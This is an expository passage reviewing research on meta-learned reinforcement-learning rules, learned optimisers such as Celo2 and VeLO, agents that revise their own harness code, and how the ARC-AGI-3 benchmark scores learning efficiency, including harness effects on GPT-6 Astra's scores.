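The table can't show whether random games are worse training material than human-designed ones, because Gaspard's search used about 225 million steps, while he estimates that the search for Disco57 needed about 34 billion. The table also doesn't test Disco103 under the conditions of its own search. In that search, large image-processing networks learned for 20 to 200 million steps, whereas Gaspard's small networks took the console's memory as input and learned for four million. The difference in networks or in training length could matter more than whether a game was in the search. Acrobot and LunarLander were new to Disco103, and it came close to DQN on the first but not the second. The other four games belong to the Atari collection used in its search, yet it barely beat the untrained rule on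 Breakout.

An apparent advantage in learning can also come from a component outside the learning rule. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained agents on Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling object, and then reversed the controls. Agents using Disco103 recovered much faster than DQN agents, leading by 0.516 on Luo's measure of performance after the switch. But DQN learns repeatedly from a store of past experience, and after the switch much of that experience still reflected the old controls. When Luo matched the capacity of the stores, DQN led by 0.090. When he cleared the store at the switch, DQN led by 0.315.

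Luo also found an ability that did depend on the rule. Agents using Disco103 could learn Catch when he multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When he kept resetting the rule's memory to zero, they could no longer learn with rewards below the normal size. The search had therefore found a rule that uses its memory to adjust to the scale of the rewards, which is useful in almost any task. Agents using the rule were not unusually good at exploring, however. In DeepSea, where an agent must make a long series of correct moves before it gets any reward, they failed at about the same depth as DQN.

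All of Disco103's training environments had a single learner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, gave each agent a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The team's progress therefore came from the partner or from habits that worked only for that pair, not from the agent becoming better at the task in general.

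Disco103 did better in Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard human-designed method for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, although the search that produced the rule never rewarded cooperation.

### Learned optimisers on larger models and longer runs

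An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights during training. Humans designed AdamW, the usual choice. A learned optimiser is a small neural network that replaces such a rule, and the outer loop trains this network by using it in many training runs. Each lifetime is then an entire training run, and the held-out tasks involve larger models, other kinds of data and longer runs.

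The most ambitious attempt was VeLO (2022). Its developers used 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), about ten times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. VeLO outperformed Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, on a wide variety of tasks, but Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that it failed to generalise to models with more than about 600 million parameters.

Some of VeLO's breadth came from the scale of its meta-training. *Celo* (2025) compares it with an optimiser of the same design that had 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. On 17 evaluation tasks, the version with less meta-training scored 0.96 and the original scored 1.41. Long runs during meta-training probably helped as well. In *PyLO* (2025), VeLO remained stable over 150,000 training steps, while μLO, an optimiser meta-trained on much shorter runs, became unstable early. VeLO's meta-training had included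 runs of 200,000 steps, so this test was shorter than some of the runs it was trained on.

Moudgil and colleagues then showed that a much smaller search could produce an optimiser that transfers further. They meta-trained Celo2 for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks in which tiny networks learned to classify 8 × 8 pixel images in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Celo2 did better than AdamW and VeLO at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its meta-training. On an image task with 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also roughly matched AdamW at training agents to play Atari games.

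The main change was to take one decision away from the learned network. In a simplified version of Celo2, the network *f* proposes a change Δ for a group of weights *p*, and a fixed formula rescales it:

$$\Delta=f(\text{gradient features}),\qquad p\leftarrow p-\eta\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_{\text{rms}}}$$

The denominator is the root mean square of the proposed changes, so proposals of (0.003, 0.004) and (3, 4) both become (0.85, 1.13). The network can therefore choose the direction of a step but not its overall size, which the user sets through the learning rate η. The earlier Celo also learned how the step size should change during a run, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large tasks. A schedule that suits a tiny network trained for 2,000 steps is specific to that task, and Celo2 cannot learn one.

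Celo2's learned component is fairly general, but it works inside an algorithm designed by humans. The full version applies orthogonalisation, a mathematical operation from the recent human-designed optimiser Muon, to the component's proposed change, and it uses Adam for some of the weights. A version without these additions still trained a GPT-2 model stably, but less well. The developers also tried seven learning rates on each new task and kept the best, as they did for AdamW.

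Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* why long runs remain difficult for learned optimisers. Most meta-training starts every practice run from a random network, so the optimiser gets a lot of practice at the beginning of training and little at the end. Its small errors also add up during a run, so it is most likely to fail in the later stages. Their method, ELO, saves the network from the point in a practice run where the loss was lowest and often starts the next run from there.

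This exposes an unskilled optimiser to difficult situations too early, and on its own it made meta-training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore have the learned optimiser imitate a human-designed expert at first. The outer loop minimises

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$$

and α rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training. At the start, the optimiser learns only to copy the expert's steps, and by the end only the loss on the task counts, so it can surpass the expert.

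Using the same four tiny image tasks and less than seven GPU-hours, ELO improved Celo2 on every large task tested. The improved version beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest scale tested, it still beat the original Celo2, but Muon did best. Learned optimisers also overfitted more than AdamW on image classification and needed stronger data augmentation.

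### Agents that rewrite their own software

A language model usually acts through a harness, a program that decides what the model sees, what it remembers, which tools it can use and when it runs. Since the harness is ordinary code, a model can rewrite it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), for example, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and tests the new versions on programming tasks. An agent that programs better might also be better at improving agents, but that is a separate skill and has to be tested separately.

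Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested how well improvements carry over to new tasks. They used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that scores players from 0 to 100, mainly on how few moves they need compared with people. Each model wrote a complete harness, played five development games through it, and received its code, scores and records of play. The model then revised the harness twice. They evaluated every version on 20 other games that had no influence on the revisions. They ran the process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which made 27 lineages.

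The first harnesses scored about the same on both sets, 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out ones. After two revisions, the development score had risen by 8.4 points and the held-out score by only 2.8. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the average benefit could be zero. The interval for the 5.6-point difference between the two gains runs from 1.8 to 9.8, which excludes zero. Two revisions were therefore enough to make the harnesses partly specific to the five development games.

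Some lineages improved or worsened by large amounts that the averages don't show. One lineage of GPT-5.6 Sol went from 29 to 54 on the held-out games. Another fell from 44 to 22 after the model replaced a continuous chain of responses with separate calls and a limited memory. That change also cut the cost per game by more than three quarters. Scores from repeated tests of a single harness had a standard deviation of about four points, so chance can't easily explain changes this large.

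The models were allowed to keep the existing harness, but they changed it in all 54 revisions, by at least 84 lines each time. Lehmann and Vahdati would have got better results by keeping whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games. The average held-out gain would have been 4.5 points, and five lineages would have got worse instead of 12. They thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test. The result suggests that the models were worse at judging their revisions than at producing them.

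Other work that Lehmann and Vahdati review supports the same conclusion. In SEAGym, a system completed 39 of 40 updates to its harness, but its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points. RRSI, by contrast, obtained improvements that transferred over 20 to 40 rounds. It limited the size of each edit and accepted a new version only if the gain was large enough relative to the noise and expense.

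Whether a harness helps a different model depends on both the harness and the model. Harnesses written by Sol did not help two other models, Terra and Luna, play better, and harnesses written by Sonnet scored close to zero even when Sol played using them. Playing well and designing good harnesses are therefore partly separate skills. The experiment did not test whether the model gets better at making improvements, because its weights and the coding tool it used for revisions stayed the same throughout.

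### Searches for algorithms and training recipes

Agents can also search for better ways to train other systems. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks in which these agents must improve a machine-learning algorithm on some datasets or games and are then scored on others. It also contains prompts that an automated process wrote to improve the agents' performance, so the outer loop selects for skill at discovering algorithms.

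One of these prompts came from a single discovery task. Some of its advice is general, such as the warning that an algorithm which improves one game at the expense of another will probably do badly on hidden games. Other parts apply only to that task, including the starting scores on the games Breakout and Freeway, a recommended range of variation between runs on Breakout, and the scores on the two games that had accompanied the best result on the hidden game Asterix. An agent that follows this prompt benefits from earlier test results, so Asterix is no longer a fair test of it. Only a different discovery task could show whether the prompt has made the agent better at discovery.

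Searches for faster training recipes often give every candidate the same short time limit. This limit serves as the candidate's lifetime, and it can affect which recipe wins because selection adapts partly to it. In one of Luo's experiments on a larger version of Catch, Disco103 with a high learning rate came close to its final score of 0.974 after about 133,000 steps. With a much lower rate, it took about 500,000 steps to come close to its final score, which was 0.995. A search with a limit of 200,000 steps would probably select the high rate, while a limit of a million steps would probably favour the low one. Luo and Li found a reversal between two whole algorithms in their navigation task, where MAPPO was ahead of Disco103 after 131,000 steps but behind it after a million.

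A recipe selected on short runs can still be useful on long ones. Muon showed its advantages in "speed-running" benchmarks, where people try to train small models as quickly as possible, and it was also the best optimiser for the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. Human researchers designed Muon, so its success isn't direct evidence about automated search. A developer can check whether a particular recipe remains useful by comparing it with the old one on longer runs and larger models before adopting it.

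### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

All these tests measure skill on new tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy as much of it as desired with built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the central part of his formula is

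$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

The numerator measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game after ten practice matches. If one started with an opening book and the other with only the rules, the second is more intelligent by this measure. In the quadratic example, the one-step learner would score higher than the system with the stored answer.

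The formula depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which nobody can calculate in general. A practical test therefore has to control priors and experience in some other way. Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, used puzzles on small coloured grids, each with a different rule that the player had to infer from a few examples. The official score came from puzzles that developers couldn't see.

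These precautions stopped developers from storing answers to particular puzzles, but not from training on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a model can repeatedly invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover the possibilities so densely that a hidden puzzle requires little new learning. The foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

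Such practice gives a model a head start on the whole family of puzzles, which Chollet's measure discounts and the benchmark's score does not.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores learning

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words or numbers. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private ones deliberately use many different mechanics.

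The score counts actions, which stand for the amount of experience a player needs. If a representative human needs *h* actions for a level on first contact with the game and the system needs *a*, the system's score for the level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that uses twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because players must combine what they learned on earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. A system that matches the human on the first three levels and fails the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, which is more than the 25% for a system that completes all five levels with twice the human's actions.

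Because every action counts, exploring lowers the score, as it does in other tests that add up performance from the start. A system that already knows the rules of a game can skip the exploration. Thinking does not lower the score, and neither does practice before the test. The score therefore accounts for only part of what Chollet calls experience, and the novelty of the private games is meant to limit the rest.

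A harness can provide a head start too. Anyone who knows the public games can write one that contains the solutions, and the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. A subtler version contains strategies that suit this kind of game. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set. With one such harness, the model Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on the game BP35. Neither game was among the three, so the harness seems to have helped with some unfamiliar games and not with others. This only partly supports the foundation's conclusion that performance on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

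For its official scores, the foundation therefore avoids harnesses with strategies for the games. The best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.5% on the semi-private set, 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on a second one, the Provider Adapter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
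|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and, when a game gets long, condenses the earlier part so that the model can continue to use it. ARC Prize says the adapter adds memory management but no information about the games.

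The gap is therefore no evidence that anyone had encoded the answers. If the model had known the games in advance, it would probably have needed less memory of its own play, and the gap should have been small. More likely, Astra works out the rules while playing and, in the Standard harness, loses some of what it has learned. RL² would have the same problem if the experimenters erased some of its activity between two episodes of a task. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that model solved all six levels of one game with these two features enabled, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

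Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, so its scores can be compared fairly across models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the widely repeated comparison with Astra's 99.9% was misleading. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how people play, since they don't forget their reasoning after every move. In that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

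Memory may also matter more than an elaborate harness. In the experiment by Lehmann and Vahdati, Astra's self-built harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, slightly less than the 99.9 it achieved with a simple harness that preserves its reasoning. The games differed, so the difference in scores is only suggestive. With Opus 5, by contrast, self-built harnesses averaged 40 on the held-out games, while one built with guidance from human developers reached 100 on all the public games.

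Astra's efficiency on private games is strong evidence that it can quickly learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. But none of these scores measures how much it had practised before the test, so they can't distinguish a general ability to learn from the effect of training on many similar games. One test would be to build new games that look like the existing ones but break their usual patterns, for example by letting objects pass through walls or changing what a control does halfway through a level. A system that relied on practice with similar games would probably need many more actions on these than on ordinary new games. Having people play the same games would show how much of the increase comes from the games being harder.
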